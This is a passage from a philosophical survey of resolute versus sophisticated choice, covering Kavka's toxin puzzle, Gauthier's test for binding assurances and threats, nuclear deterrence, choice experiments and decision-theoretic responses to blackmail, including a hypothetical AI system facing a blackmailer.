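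He therefore looks at courses of action as wholes. The farmer can give a sincere assurance and later change his mind and break it. But he cannot choose that as a single course of action, because giving a sincere assurance involves intending to keep it. The best course the farmer can choose is to give the assurance and keep it.

Gauthier generalises this by counting a way of deliberating as rational if and only if using it does the most to make one's life go well, considering both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible. An act is rational if and only if a rational way of deliberating adequately supports it. So it can be rational for the farmer to return the help even though he knows he would do better at that moment not to. Gauthier restricts this to commitments that leave a person better off than she could have expected to be without making any.

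### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a case in which carrying out the plan benefits no one. A billionaire offers a woman $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will reliably detect whether she intends to drink it. If she does, the money will be in her account by ten tomorrow morning, and she is free to change her mind before the afternoon.

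She would gladly be ill for a day in return for $1 million, but drinking the toxin does nothing to bring her the money. She can't plan to form the intention and drop it after midnight, because someone who plans to drop an intention does not have it. The contract forbids precommitments, such as an agreement to give everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she fails to drink. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. Nor can she persuade herself that drinking goes together with winning, because nobody has received the offer before. (Alternatively, Kavka suggests, past winners drank less often than past losers.)

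The scanner detects only the woman's intention at midnight, whereas the driver in the first version of the hitchhiker's story judged what the hitchhiker would actually do. The best outcome for the woman is therefore to sincerely intend to drink the toxin, collect the money and then not drink it. She might reach that outcome by reconsidering in the morning, but she cannot plan to do so.

Kavka concludes that she cannot form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. He thinks intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, and not commands that she could simply give herself at midnight. The million-dollar prize gives her a strong reason to intend to drink, but she has no reason to drink and a very good reason not to. He says people's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as their evidence limits what they can believe.

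Gauthier agrees that if she thinks of herself as rational, she can intend to drink only if she expects that drinking will not be irrational. But he thinks drinking would be rational, so nothing prevents her from intending it. In his version, a donor who is good at detecting intentions replaces the scanner, and the time for drinking is eight in the morning. Suppose she could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timed lock that releases the toxin at eight. If the donor accepted this as evidence of her intention, the $1 million would be well worth a miserable night and a day's illness. Simply making up her mind to drink would be better still, because it would bring the same money without the miserable night. Someone who thinks drinking is irrational has to say that she can make up her mind to drink only by getting around her own rationality.

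The couch example shows that she would benefit from making sure that she drinks, but not that drinking is rational for someone whose hands are free, because the woman on the couch has no decision left to make at eight. Gauthier also has to claim that her reasons for drinking can come from her reasons for forming the intention. Kavka holds that an intention depends on reasons for the act, and that the benefits of having the intention are not such reasons.

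Bratman also rejects Gauthier's solution, although plans are central to his own theory. Thoma describes a common intuition, which Bratman calls the standard view, that whether an act is a good means to someone's ends depends on how well it serves the preferences she has when she acts. This intuition counts against drinking, because when the time comes the woman either already has the money or has lost it, and drinking would only make her ill. If she drank because of what she had decided the night before, she would be letting the "dead hand of the past" control her.

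Verbeek notes that, for Bratman, people need plans because they have limited information, have limited ability to process it, and are sometimes indifferent between their options. None of this gives the woman a reason to drink, because she knows all the relevant facts, has almost nothing to calculate, and is far from indifferent. But on this view, a clear-headed person who knows what she will have reason to do misses out on the $1 million.

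Brian Hedden holds, more generally, that rationality concerns only the agent at a time. On this view, an intention formed at midnight has no authority of its own over a choice the next day. The woman might treat it as evidence that she once saw a good reason to drink, but she remembers the reason, and it no longer applies. The view also implies that the sophisticated hitchhiker dies without having been irrational at any moment. A defender can point out that a group may also do badly even though each member acts rationally.

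Defenders of resolute choice can answer that a person who plans decides what she will do later, whereas members of a group cannot decide for each other. Gauthier's argument can also start from a single moment, since the woman can ask at midnight which way of deliberating would serve her best. But this does not settle whether she should still deliberate that way the next day, when she has already gained the benefit of being that sort of person.

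### Making oneself irrational

The most serious challenge to Gauthier is consistent with nearly everything he says about the benefits. In Parfit's story about the robber, it is rational for the man to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Similarly, it might be rational for the farmer to convince himself that returning help is rational, because he could then give a sincere assurance, but this useful belief would still be false. Gauthier discusses an objector who argues this way and who, he says, might be Parfit.

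Gauthier traces the objector's position to a supposed parallel between action and belief, rather than accusing him of contradicting himself. We judge beliefs by whether they are true, and a belief does not become true or well supported because holding it benefits the believer. In Verbeek's example, a person in Stalin's Russia might have been safer if she believed everything the Communist Party claimed. The objector holds that actions have a similar standard, which Gauthier calls success. An act meets it if it makes the agent's life go as well as possible from then on. Gauthier thinks no such standard applies to individual acts. The agent's aim is that her life go well, and if people who judge each act by its success do worse by that aim, they should not deliberate that way. He argues that an account of rational deliberation is better if deliberating rationally does not defeat its own purpose.

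Gauthier supports this by pointing to a difference between action and belief. Someone may know that a belief would make her life go better even though it is not supported by evidence. But at the moment of acting, nobody can recognise both that an act would make her life go better and that ways of deliberating aimed at success do not support it, because recognising the benefit would itself support the act. Verbeek objects that Gauthier compares the wrong things, since the counterpart of a better life is having more true beliefs. A person may happen to gain more true beliefs by ignoring the evidence, just as she may happen to gain by buying a lottery ticket at poor odds, but in neither case can she recognise this at the time. So Verbeek thinks a rational way of choosing is still like a rational way of forming beliefs, because each aims at something it may fail to achieve, and success alone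 cannot show that it is the right way.

Verbeek's comparison fits a lucky ticket better than the toxin, because the woman can see in advance that being disposed to drink will pay. A closer parallel would be a student whose only available teacher accepts only people who share his mistaken theory about one small matter. She would learn many truths by adopting the theory, and it might be worth her while, but few people would say that this made the theory reasonable to believe. If action works the same way, the objector is right about the toxin. Gauthier has to show why the benefits of being willing to drink can make drinking rational when the benefits of a belief cannot make it reasonable. His explanation is that belief aims at truth, while an action has no aim apart from the agent's own. The objector can reply that an act aims to improve what the agent can still improve.

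### Whether success can settle the matter

Verbeek also criticises inferring that a way of choosing is rational because it succeeds, a strategy he finds in both Gauthier and McClennen. The philosopher David Velleman calls this strategy circular, since choosing a theory of rational choice for its benefits already relies on a view of how to choose. Verbeek hesitates to agree, because a defender may deny that accepting such a theory is a matter of believing something true. But he thinks the strategy looks suspicious in the toxin case. Resoluteness benefits people there partly because of how the donor responds to it, so using the strategy comes close to arguing that people should believe resoluteness is rational because believing it benefits them.

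He then considers three people whose preferences over the same outcomes change, and argues that each should choose in a different way. One wants to minimise her greatest possible regret. For any event, her regret is the difference between what she received and the most she could have received by choosing differently. She can take prize B at once, or give it up and choose later between A and C. Each prize depends on which of three events occurs, and she has no idea how likely they are.

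| Prize | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Greatest regret with A, B and C available | Greatest regret with only A and C available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | – |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

Suppose A is initially the best option for an agent who wants to avoid regret, but once B is no longer available, she would regret choosing C less than choosing A. Verbeek argues that she should still choose A, because regret concerns what she could have had, so she should continue to take B into account. This makes her resolute in the same way as Machina's agent.

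Another person is considering an addictive drug. He would most like to try it and then stop, but he foresees that once he has tried it, he will want to continue. Verbeek thinks he should be sophisticated and abstain, because he probably won't have the willpower to stop and would probably regret becoming addicted.

The last example, which Verbeek takes from Gauthier, is a boy called Mark. Mark cannot stand girls, but he has noticed that slightly older boys become infatuated with them and expects that he will too. He could protect himself by enrolling in an all-male military boarding school, which he would hate. Verbeek thinks Mark should let his preferences change rather than enrol or resolve to stay away from girls, since either he does not yet understand what he would be missing or his values are developing as they should.

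Mark's case is awkward for McClennen. If the older Mark would rather stay at home and avoid girls than be at the boarding school, where sophisticated choice would send him, then resolving to avoid girls is better for both his younger and older selves. The resolution therefore counts as a Pareto improvement, though a foolish one. This comparison leaves out making no plan, which gives the older self his best outcome.

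Verbeek concludes that success is only one consideration among several, and that any of the three ways of choosing can be right, depending on the circumstances. The examples support this for people whose preferences change with time or with the options available. They offer weaker support in the hitchhiker and toxin cases, where the ranking of the outcomes is stable. Being alive and $1,000 poorer is better than being dead, and $1 million with a day's illness is better than neither. In these two cases, Gauthier's opponents have to rely on the argument that a beneficial disposition can produce irrational acts.

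### When preferences change

Thoma makes a similar point directly against Gauthier's argument. Gauthier judges a way of deliberating by how well it serves the agent's ends, and Thoma notes that decision theorists usually identify those ends with the agent's preferences over outcomes. If the preferences change, so does the standard. Before the coffee break, the best way of deliberating leads the viewer to watch one episode and stop. After the first episode, the best way is one that would have let her plan to watch two and then do so. Gauthier therefore cannot tell her that she should resist because resisting is part of the best way of deliberating, since by her present preferences it isn't.

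In 1997 Gauthier suggested that people in this position keep some preferences about how to choose in similar situations in future. The viewer who wants a second episode today may still want to watch only one tomorrow. Always following these more distant preferences would serve her much better than always giving in. But as Thoma points out, she would prefer a third policy, resisting every time except this one. Gauthier can exclude this policy only by assuming that she must treat similar cases alike, which the aim of satisfying her preferences does not require.

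One could say instead that the viewer's wish for a second episode misrepresents what she really cares about. Thoma finds this attractive, partly because the wish is so short-lived. But then the viewer should stop after one episode because that serves her real concerns, and neither Gauthier's argument nor McClennen's is needed. A momentary preference can also be the truer one. Thoma's example is a woman in labour who asks for an epidural after resolving not to have one.

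Thoma allows an exception when a person's deeper concerns don't determine whether she should prefer one episode or two. Adopting one of these rankings and keeping to it can then save her from watching nothing, which is worse on any ranking consistent with those concerns. Like the plan that protects someone with incomplete preferences from a money pump, this settles only what her deeper concerns leave open.

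Thoma's criticism therefore leaves Gauthier in a stronger position in the farmers' case than in cases of temptation. The farmer wants the same things before and after his neighbour helps him, and a single standard applies throughout. Gauthier's defence of resolute choice works best when preferences stay the same, although the topic arose from cases in which they change. Gauthier concedes that no account can guarantee that acting on one's reasons will always make one's life go as well as possible, because people deliberate from changing points in time.

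### How much a later self will give up

A justification for following the plan is of little practical use if nobody can do so. Piper argues in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that resolute choice takes fairly ordinary abilities. A person has to rank the plan above the alternatives, remember that ranking when the time comes, and be reliably disposed to act on it. Piper sees this as an exercise of reason, not willpower.

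Jaffray thinks it is unrealistic to expect a later self to accept any sacrifice, however large, to avoid a dominated plan. So he proposes a procedure that limits how much each self must give up.

The decision-maker first lists undominated plans. She finds each one by assigning every possible event a positive weight, as if it were a probability, and working backwards through the tree to the plan with the highest average payoff. Different weights give different plans. She then works backwards again, and at each choice node she considers what her later self would accept. That self will accept her part of a plan if its value to her is at most a fixed amount below the best she knows she could secure. A plan stays on the list only if every self who might have to carry out part of it accepts that part. The first self then chooses the remaining plan she values most.

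Jaffray's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, illustrates this. Suppose the agent values a bet on black or on yellow as if it had a 25 per cent chance of winning. After heads, a bet on red is worth $33.33 to her and a bet on black, with the extra $2, is worth $27. So if she plans to bet on black after heads and on yellow after tails, whichever later self acts must give up $6.33 to follow the plan.

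If the limit is $10, both possible later selves accept the plan, which the first self values at $35.33. If it is $5, they reject the plan, and the first self enters and bets on red after either toss, which she values at $33.33. She values staying out of the game at $1 more, but the procedure excludes staying out because it is dominated. That exclusion is questionable when the limit is $5, because the only plan that dominates staying out is the one her later selves will not carry out. In other trees, every undominated plan on the list may be unacceptable to at least one self, and then the procedure fails.

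### Experiments

In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito (2007) tested how 50 students at the University of York actually choose in such trees. They use "naive" for what this report calls "myopic". Their trees could identify people who prefer £30 for sure to an 80 per cent chance of £50, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of £50 to a 25 per cent chance of £30. Like the Allais preferences, this pattern violates the independence axiom.

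The most revealing tree has the same structure as McClennen's choice between a ticket and a draw. A participant could take a slightly improved version of the 25 per cent chance of £30, or enter a draw with a 25 per cent chance of getting to choose between £30 for sure and the gamble on £50. Given the preferences above, a naive participant enters the draw and then takes the £30, a resolute one enters and then gambles, and a sophisticated one takes the improved ticket.

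Each student faced three sets of four trees, with prizes from £0 to £150. Hey and Lotito recorded the students' choices and asked how much they would pay to play each tree, which gave 24 observations for each student. They needed that many because people in such experiments change their answer to a repeated question about 25 to 35 per cent of the time. To encourage honest bids, they auctioned one randomly drawn tree in each group of five students. The highest bidder paid the second-highest bid out of a £20 participation fee and received whatever she had won in that tree. Hey and Lotito then fitted statistical models of naive, resolute and sophisticated choice to each student's answers and classified the student by the model that fitted best.

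Most of the students were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. Assuming a different form for the students' preferences would have changed the classification of only two. But the data make it easier to identify sophisticated people than to tell naive people from resolute ones. In Hey and Lotito's model, naive and resolute people make the same bids, because both value a tree by the best plan it contains. They differ only in what they choose after a draw, and each student made at most six such choices. The students' answers were also unstable, so some students may be in the wrong group.

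Later experiments used simpler tasks. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, had participants allocate money twice, with a random event in between, and counted myopic and naive people as separate types. Caferra, Hey and colleagues, in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, also used two allocations but left the odds unclear. Their study compared a session with real payments to one without, and included a separate category for people who conform to expected utility theory, because they have no inconsistency to deal with.

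Georgalos (2016) ran an experiment on portfolio choice with unclear odds and got nearly the opposite result to Hey and Lotito. Among the participants whose choices showed that unclear odds mattered to them, most were sophisticated, and only a few were naive or resolute. The two experiments differed in both the task and the kind of uncertainty, so they don't establish how common resolute choosers are in general, but they are evidence that some people behave like one.

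The classifications also do not show why people behave resolutely. A participant who gambles after the draw may be keeping a commitment although she would now rather take the £30, or she may, like Machina's agent, have no such preference. The experiment cannot distinguish between these cases, and only in the first does she act against her preferences in the way that Gustafsson calls irrational.

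## Promises and failed threats: which plans still bind

Keeping to every plan whatever happened would be mere stubbornness. Someone who has decided to be resolute therefore needs a standard for deciding which of her plans still bind her when things turn out badly.

The most demanding standard is that a plan binds an agent if it was the best one to adopt, given what she knew at the time. Gauthier used to defend this view, but in *Assure and Threaten* he argued instead that a commitment binds her only if carrying it out leaves her better off than she would have expected to be without any commitment. McClennen's justification of resolute choice suggests another standard, that a plan binds her only if her earlier and later selves both endorse it.

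The hitchhiker's plan to pay meets all three standards, so her case does not help us choose among them. Cases in which something unforeseen happens do not help much either, because both of Gauthier's views allow a person to reconsider then. The standards give different results when a person foresaw that things might go badly, judged the risk worth taking, and was unlucky.

### The harvest and the lane

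In the harvest case, once the neighbour has helped the farmer, returning the help takes effort and gains the farmer nothing. But even after returning it, he is better off than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone, so his commitment passes Gauthier's test.

Gauthier contrasts this with a story about a threat. Two farmers share a stretch of lane to the public road and have always maintained it together. The farmer further from the road now proposes to stop, reasoning that the nearer farmer needs the lane anyway and will maintain it alone. The nearer farmer considers threatening to let it fall into disrepair. A ruined lane would leave his neighbour worse off than continuing to share the work. It would also leave the nearer farmer worse off than doing all the work himself. As in the harvest case, a bluff would not work.

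| Ranking | Harvest, for the farmer who gives the assurance | Lane, for the farmer who threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Best | He gets help and does not return it | His neighbour goes on sharing the work |
| Second | He gets help and returns it | He maintains the lane alone |
| Worst | He harvests alone | The lane falls into disrepair |

In the harvest case, the farmer gets his second-best outcome by keeping his word, whereas he would have got his worst if he had made no commitment. In the lane case, making no commitment would have given him his second-best outcome, and he ends up with his worst if he carries out the failed threat.

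The same is true of threats in general, as Gauthier understands them. He counts something as a threat only if the person who makes it would lose something by carrying it out. A farmer who says he won't help unless he gets help first is not making a threat, because he loses nothing by withholding help. Someone who makes a threat must expect to lose more by carrying it out than by giving way. If the threat fails, carrying it out can pass the test only if she misjudged one of those losses.

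An assurance has to be honoured once it has worked, so the person honouring it has usually gained something by giving it. A threat that works does not have to be carried out, so a person deciding whether to carry one out already knows that it failed.

To apply the test, an agent first rules out any act if intending it from the start would have made her earlier actions impossible. A person can buy a plane ticket to Boston without intending to fly, so she may still stay at home. But nobody can sincerely promise help while intending to withhold it. The agent then compares the best remaining act with what she would have expected if she had made no commitment. She does that act if it is better, but if it is worse, she may do whatever is best from now on.

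Before he threatens anything, the farmer on the lane can see that he would have no good reason to let the lane deteriorate. He can't sincerely threaten to do something he expects to have good reason not to do, so he makes no threat, and his neighbour stops working on the lane.

An anonymous referee pointed out a difficulty with the comparison. Suppose the farmer in the harvest case falls and breaks his leg on his way to give the assurance, then receives help worth more than returning it will cost him. The bargain itself was good, but given the injury, he would have done better to stay at home. Under a literal reading of the test, he therefore no longer has to return the help. Gauthier mentions the problem in general terms and leaves it for another occasion.

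### Why Gauthier gave up his defence of deterrence

Nuclear deterrence has the same structure as the lane case. *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986) describes two nuclear powers, one of which is tempted to attack the other. The threatened nation most wants to avoid an attack, but if attacked, it would rather not retaliate, because retaliation would leave it even worse off. If the potential attacker knows this and believes the other side is rational, it has no reason to fear retaliation.

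In 1984 Gauthier argued that retaliation could nonetheless be rational. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reconstructs his argument as follows. Intending to retaliate is a nation's best option because it makes an attack less likely. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. So if intending to retaliate is rational, retaliating must be rational too.

The philosopher Mark Vorobej accepted this argument's premise, that an act is rational if it expresses the disposition that it is best to have, but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that a disposition to retaliate is best before an attack but not after one. Retaliating after an attack is therefore irrational, and so was intending to do it. MacIntosh considers the reply that a disposition people give up as soon as it fails would not deter anyone. He answers that this gives the leader a reason to be steadfast before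 the attack, but that after it, it is better for her to be the kind of person who reconsiders.

Gauthier's own reason for changing his mind is that someone whose threat fails learns that making it was not the best course of action open to her, as she had believed when she made it. He thinks she would be ignoring this new knowledge if she carried the threat out. This holds even if she expected the threat to fail, since a threat that will probably fail can still be worth making when success would bring a great benefit and failure would do little harm. The farmer who gets his help has learned nothing of the kind, because his assurance had the effect he wanted.

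This argument is less decisive than it looks. The person who made the threat believed that it offered the best prospects, and its failure does not show that she was wrong, just as a bet at excellent odds can be worth taking even if it loses. She has learned that carrying out the threat can now only add to her losses. That is a good reason not to carry it out, but it resembles the reason Gauthier's opponents give for not returning help, which is that doing so brings no further benefit. The difference is that the farmer gained something through his commitment. Gauthier's test depends on that gain being important enough to separate the two cases.

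### A risky promise

Another example shows a drawback of the test. A farmer again wants his neighbour's help, but this time chance determines how much mutual help will benefit him. Gauthier uses the following figures to measure how well each person's life goes.

| Outcome | Farmer | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Neither helps | 5 | 9 |
| Both help, and the farmer is lucky (80 per cent) | 8 | 10 |
| Both help, and the farmer is unlucky (20 per cent) | 0 | 10 |
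| The neighbour helps, but the farmer does not | 10 | 0 |

If the farmer promises to return the help whatever happens, he can expect 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4. That is more than the 5 he gets without help, so the promise is worth making. But he learns whether he was lucky before he has to keep the promise. If he was unlucky, keeping it leaves him with 0, which is less than the 5 he would have had if he had never made it, so under Gauthier's test the promise no longer binds him.

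The farmer can therefore sincerely promise only to return the help if he is lucky. His neighbour can work out that this promise is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to him, and he refuses to help because refusing gets him 9. An unconditional promise would have been worth 10 to the neighbour, and he would have accepted it. The farmer ends up with 5 when he could have expected 6.4.

On these figures, an unconditional promise is worth making if the chance of good luck is above 62.5 per cent, but the neighbour will accept a conditional promise only if that chance is above 90 per cent. Between 62.5 and 90 per cent, both farmers would gain in expectation from an unconditional promise, but the test does not allow it.

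Gauthier judges ways of deliberating by how well they make a person's life go, so this result is awkward for him. An obvious remedy is for the farmer to ask, when the time comes to act, whether his original decision was right given what he knew then, and to keep his promise if it was. This is Gauthier's earlier standard, on which a plan binds if it was best when adopted. It would allow the farmer to make the risky promise, but it would also require people to carry out failed threats that had been worth making.

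Gauthier declines to return to the old standard. A person who followed it would have better prospects at the outset, but she might later have to keep following a plan that she could see was leading her to disaster. Gauthier thinks she would then be acting directly against her own aim. He accepts that rejecting the standard means a rational person will sometimes be unable to make a promise or a threat that would have helped her greatly.

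| Standard | Harvest, after the neighbour has helped | Risky promise, after bad luck | Lane, after the threat has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best when adopted | Binds | Binds | Binds, if the threat was worth making |
| Better than no commitment | Binds | Does not bind | Does not bind |
| Endorsed by both selves | Binds | Does not bind | Does not bind |

The last two rows match because nobody's preferences change in these stories. A person would hardly adopt a plan that her earlier self rejected, so the result depends on whether her later self endorses it. If her preferences are stable, her later self will endorse the plan in much the same cases where it passes Gauthier's test.

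McClennen's formal rule is closer to the first row. In the Allais tree, it requires the agent to gamble even if her later self would prefer the sure million. His justification of resolute choice therefore covers fewer plans than his rule does.

### From single threats to policies

Gauthier argues that his test is less restrictive than these cases suggest, because people also commit themselves to policies. His example is a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts its prices. On some occasion, retaliating may cost the firm more than it gains, even taking its reputation into account. But the firm can compare retaliating with never having had the policy. If the policy has brought or will bring the firm enough to outweigh this loss, the firm is better off with the policy and the commitment passes the test.

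In the risky promise, for example, a farmer gains 3 each time he is lucky, because he gets 8 instead of 5, and loses 5 each time he is unlucky. After two lucky promises he is 6 ahead, so he can keep an unlucky one and still be 1 better off than if he had never adopted the policy. If his first promise is unlucky, he has to count on future gains. Each further promise is worth 1.4 on average, so he needs to expect at least four more to make up the loss, and a farmer who is about to retire to Florida cannot expect any.

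One objection is that the farmer keeps his past gains whether or not he honours the present promise. But the same is true of the farmer who has already had help with his harvest, so anyone who accepts Gauthier's reasoning in that case has no special ground for rejecting it here. Gauthier also gives no rule for how broad a policy may be, which is a more serious difficulty. If a person can count the gains from all her commitments together, a run of profitable promises could oblige her to carry out a ruinous threat. Gauthier has in mind policies that cover threats of a certain kind, but the test needs a way to define those kinds.

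Gauthier sets one limit, which concerns apocalyptic threats, those that would bring utter disaster on the person who made them if they failed and she carried them out. Such a threat might still offer her the best prospects if the chance of failure were small enough. But no policy of threatening could bring benefits large enough to make up for the disaster, so she would be worse off than if she had never adopted one. It would not be rational for her to carry out the threat, so she cannot sincerely make it. Gauthier concludes that rational deterrence has limits he had failed to recognise.

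Even ordinary threats may depend on other people's irrationality. Gauthier suggests that it may be rational to adopt a policy of resisting people who go about making threats, and that threats might be pointless if everyone were fully rational. Refusing to pay a blackmailer, however, can itself be a kind of threat. Gauthier moved further towards cooperation in later essays. According to *Rational Deliberation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he came to think that rational people follow strategies that together give a better outcome than they would reach if each made the best reply to the others. Letting the lane fall into disrepair is the worst outcome for both farmers, so a theory of this kind favours assurances over threats.

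### Kroon on anger and deterrence

Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, agrees that carrying out an apocalyptic threat would be irrational, but denies that this prevents a rational person from making one. He assumes conditions that favour deterrence: the danger of nuclear attack is real, threatening to retaliate is by far the best way to prevent it, and the threat is very unlikely to fail.

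One argument against him is that no rational person would deliberately arrange to act irrationally. Kroon replies with the case of Smith, who would become psychotic if a certain thing were done to her, with disastrous consequences for whoever did it. Her condition protects her, so she turns down a cure, which seems sensible. But Smith does not intend to behave psychotically, and she could not identify with the person she would become. Kroon needs a case in which the agent intends to retaliate.

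According to Kroon, anger can give a leader a conditional intention to retaliate, even if she knows that revenge would be pointless. The leader imagines that an enemy has destroyed her country despite everything she did to show how much she cared about it. The thought enrages her, and in imagination she chooses revenge. Her anger comes from attachments that she really has, so she can recognise the vengeful person as herself. She therefore keeps her weapons and makes sure that no lengthy review would delay their use. Her enemies can see that an otherwise rational person might well retaliate in those circumstances.

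People who watch a violent film often overestimate how brave or ruthless they would be, and the leader might be making the same mistake. Kroon grants that this is a problem when the victim would be someone else. For example, the United States had trouble making credible threats to retaliate for an attack on Western Europe. But he thinks anger is a more reliable guide when the attack would be on one's own country.

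It also seems odd that the leader could be fully rational if her threat might lead her to do something irrational. Kroon accepts that whether she is fully rational is partly a matter of luck. If the enemy attacks and she retaliates, she turns out to be less than fully rational, while another leader with the same state of mind remains fully rational because her enemy holds back.

But Kroon's leader is not a resolute chooser. A resolute chooser carries out her plan because she thinks she has reason to, whereas this leader will retaliate only if she stops being rational, which is what her enemy fears. If he could predict her as accurately as the driver predicts the hitchhiker, her threat would deter him only to the extent that she was actually likely to become irrational. Kroon may have shown that a rational person can make an apocalyptic threat, but he agrees with Gauthier that it would not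 bind her.

### MacIntosh's criticisms

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that Gauthier's new test does badly by Gauthier's own criterion, which is that the best way of deliberating is the one that makes life go best. By that criterion, a leader who faces a likely attack should want to be able to threaten retaliation. Her prospects are better under the old standard, because refusing to threaten protects her against an unlikely disaster but exposes her to one that is almost certain.

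Gauthier answers that an agent cannot rationally intend to do something irrational. MacIntosh replies that Gauthier is assuming what is in dispute, since retaliation is not irrational on the old standard. He also questions why the disadvantage of carrying out a commitment should count against threats but not against promises. In both cases, the agent has to pass up an option she would then prefer. He suggests the difference is that a person who keeps a promise can console herself that she is still better off for having made it. He does not find either standard obviously more intuitive.

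Gauthier's paper gives a reason for treating promises and threats differently. Making and keeping a promise can be part of the best course of action open to the farmer, but making and carrying out a threat cannot, because he would have done better to give way from the start. MacIntosh's point about prospects still stands, since the leader has to decide before she knows whether the threat will work.

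MacIntosh's next objection, which he calls the reversion problem, is a version of Vorobej's and applies even to the harvest. Before the neighbour helps, the farmer does best by intending to return the help, but afterwards he does best by intending not to. His aim is the same throughout, so if he chooses his intentions by how well they serve it, he will change his mind as soon as he has received the help. His neighbour can foresee this and will not help him.

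Gauthier replied, in correspondence that MacIntosh reports, that an agent whose commitments lapsed in this way would not be deliberating in the most advantageous way, because other people would know that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but he doubts that Gauthier has described a way of deliberating that avoids the problem. As stated, the test does rule out the change of mind, since the farmer could not have given a sincere assurance while intending to break it. MacIntosh can ask why the farmer should keep respecting that restriction after it has served its purpose. But if he assumes that the farmer may choose his intentions afresh at every moment, he relies on something very close to separability, which resolute choosers reject.

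He also argues that Gauthier's theory contradicts itself. Suppose a leader could have someone brainwash her into wanting to retaliate if attacked. She has good reason to do this because it would probably save her country, but she also has good reason not to, because it would give her an intention that Gauthier considers irrational. The contradiction follows only if every act that would produce an irrational intention is itself irrational. A defender can deny this, since in Parfit's story of the robber it seemed sensible for the man to take a drug that would make him irrational. But this reply is awkward for Gauthier, who wanted a theory on which rational people would not have to make themselves irrational to do well.

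MacIntosh's own solution is that a rational person should change what she wants. The leader at first wants to minimize all harm. When she needs to make a threat, she comes to want to minimize all harm except any she had to threaten to prevent an attack. If the attack comes, she now most wants to retaliate, so she has no reason to go back on her threat. She would drop it only if she had good reason to change her desires again, or if she discovered that the threat could never have made this enemy less likely to attack. MacIntosh thinks she would not need a hypnotist to change her desires. A rational person who wants an end comes to want the means to it without outside help, and he believes her other desires would adjust in the same way.

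This proposal allows the apocalyptic threats that Gauthier came to reject. It also gives up resolute choice, because the leader who retaliates is doing what she prefers at the time. Gustafsson would say much the same of her as of the professor who revises her preferences to escape a money pump. MacIntosh expects critics to call the change of desires bad faith. He answers that any theory that forbids the change would contradict itself, for the same reason he thinks Gauthier's does. His defence therefore also depends on the claim that forbidding an intention means forbidding whatever would produce it.

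## Refusing blackmail

A person who resolves never to pay blackmailers is making a threat of her own. If someone blackmails her anyway, refusing will hurt them both, and by then she would do better to pay. Whether resoluteness can protect her therefore depends on what she does when her threat has failed to deter the blackmailer.

### Threats against people who will pay

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher has obtained its source code, so he can predict its choices perfectly, and he has written a computer virus that would crash the market. The virus would activate a day after its release, and the system could stop it only by sending him $100 million before then. If the virus activates, he and the system each lose at least $150 million. He hates risk, so he releases it only if he is quite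 sure that the system will pay.

Suppose the system follows CDT. Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million, refusing costs $150 million, and nothing the system does can undo the release. So it pays, and the researcher, who foresees this, releases the virus. A system that follows EDT would also pay, since it already knows that the virus is out. A system that would refuse never receives the demand and loses nothing. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a follower of CDT designing such a system would build one that refuses.

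A resolute follower of CDT can get the same protection if it settles on a plan before the researcher obtains its code. At that point, planning to pay would cost it $100 million and planning to refuse would cost it nothing, so it plans to refuse. As long as the researcher never errs, the agent never has to carry out the plan.

If he does sometimes err, the plan has a cost. Suppose he predicts correctly 90 per cent of the time, whatever the system is disposed to do. A system that would refuse receives the demand 10 per cent of the time and loses $150 million when it does, which averages $15 million. A system that would pay receives it 90 per cent of the time, for an average loss of $90 million. In general, if the blackmailer demands d, threatens a harm of h and predicts correctly with probability a, refusing is the better plan when

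(1 − a)h < ad, or equivalently a > h/(h + d).

In the virus case, he needs to be right more than 60 per cent of the time.

When the researcher wrongly expects payment, the system is in the same position as Gauthier's farmer after his threat to neglect the lane has failed. Refusing costs it $150 million, whereas without a commitment it would have paid and lost $100 million. Under Gauthier's test, a commitment binds only if keeping it turns out better than having made none, so the system may pay. Like the farmer, it can foresee this, so it cannot sincerely resolve to refuse. A researcher who predicts well will therefore release the virus.

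A policy of refusing every blackmailer is easier to justify, like the firm's policy of retaliating against price cuts. Deterring a blackmailer saves the system $100 million, and refusing one who wasn't deterred costs it $50 million more than paying, so deterring one makes up for refusing two.

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case that rules out this justification. Someone has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people will react, though not infallible. The victim is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage anyone else. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, but this person is already being blackmailed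 and can no longer avoid it. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

The low price makes paying seem obviously right, but it also favours planning to pay. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, refusing is the better plan only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million cases. If he is right 99 per cent of the time, someone who would refuse can expect to lose $10,000, while someone who would pay can expect to lose 99 cents, so a resolute chooser would plan to pay. The disagreement with Schwarz is easier to see in the virus case, where refusing is clearly the better plan even if the researcher often makes mistakes.

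Schwarz also questions the claim that people who refuse do better. Among people who have received a blackmailer's demand, those who pay do better. Those who would refuse do better only if we also count how rarely they receive a demand. A resolute chooser can accept both points, because she chose her plan before she knew whether anyone would blackmail her.

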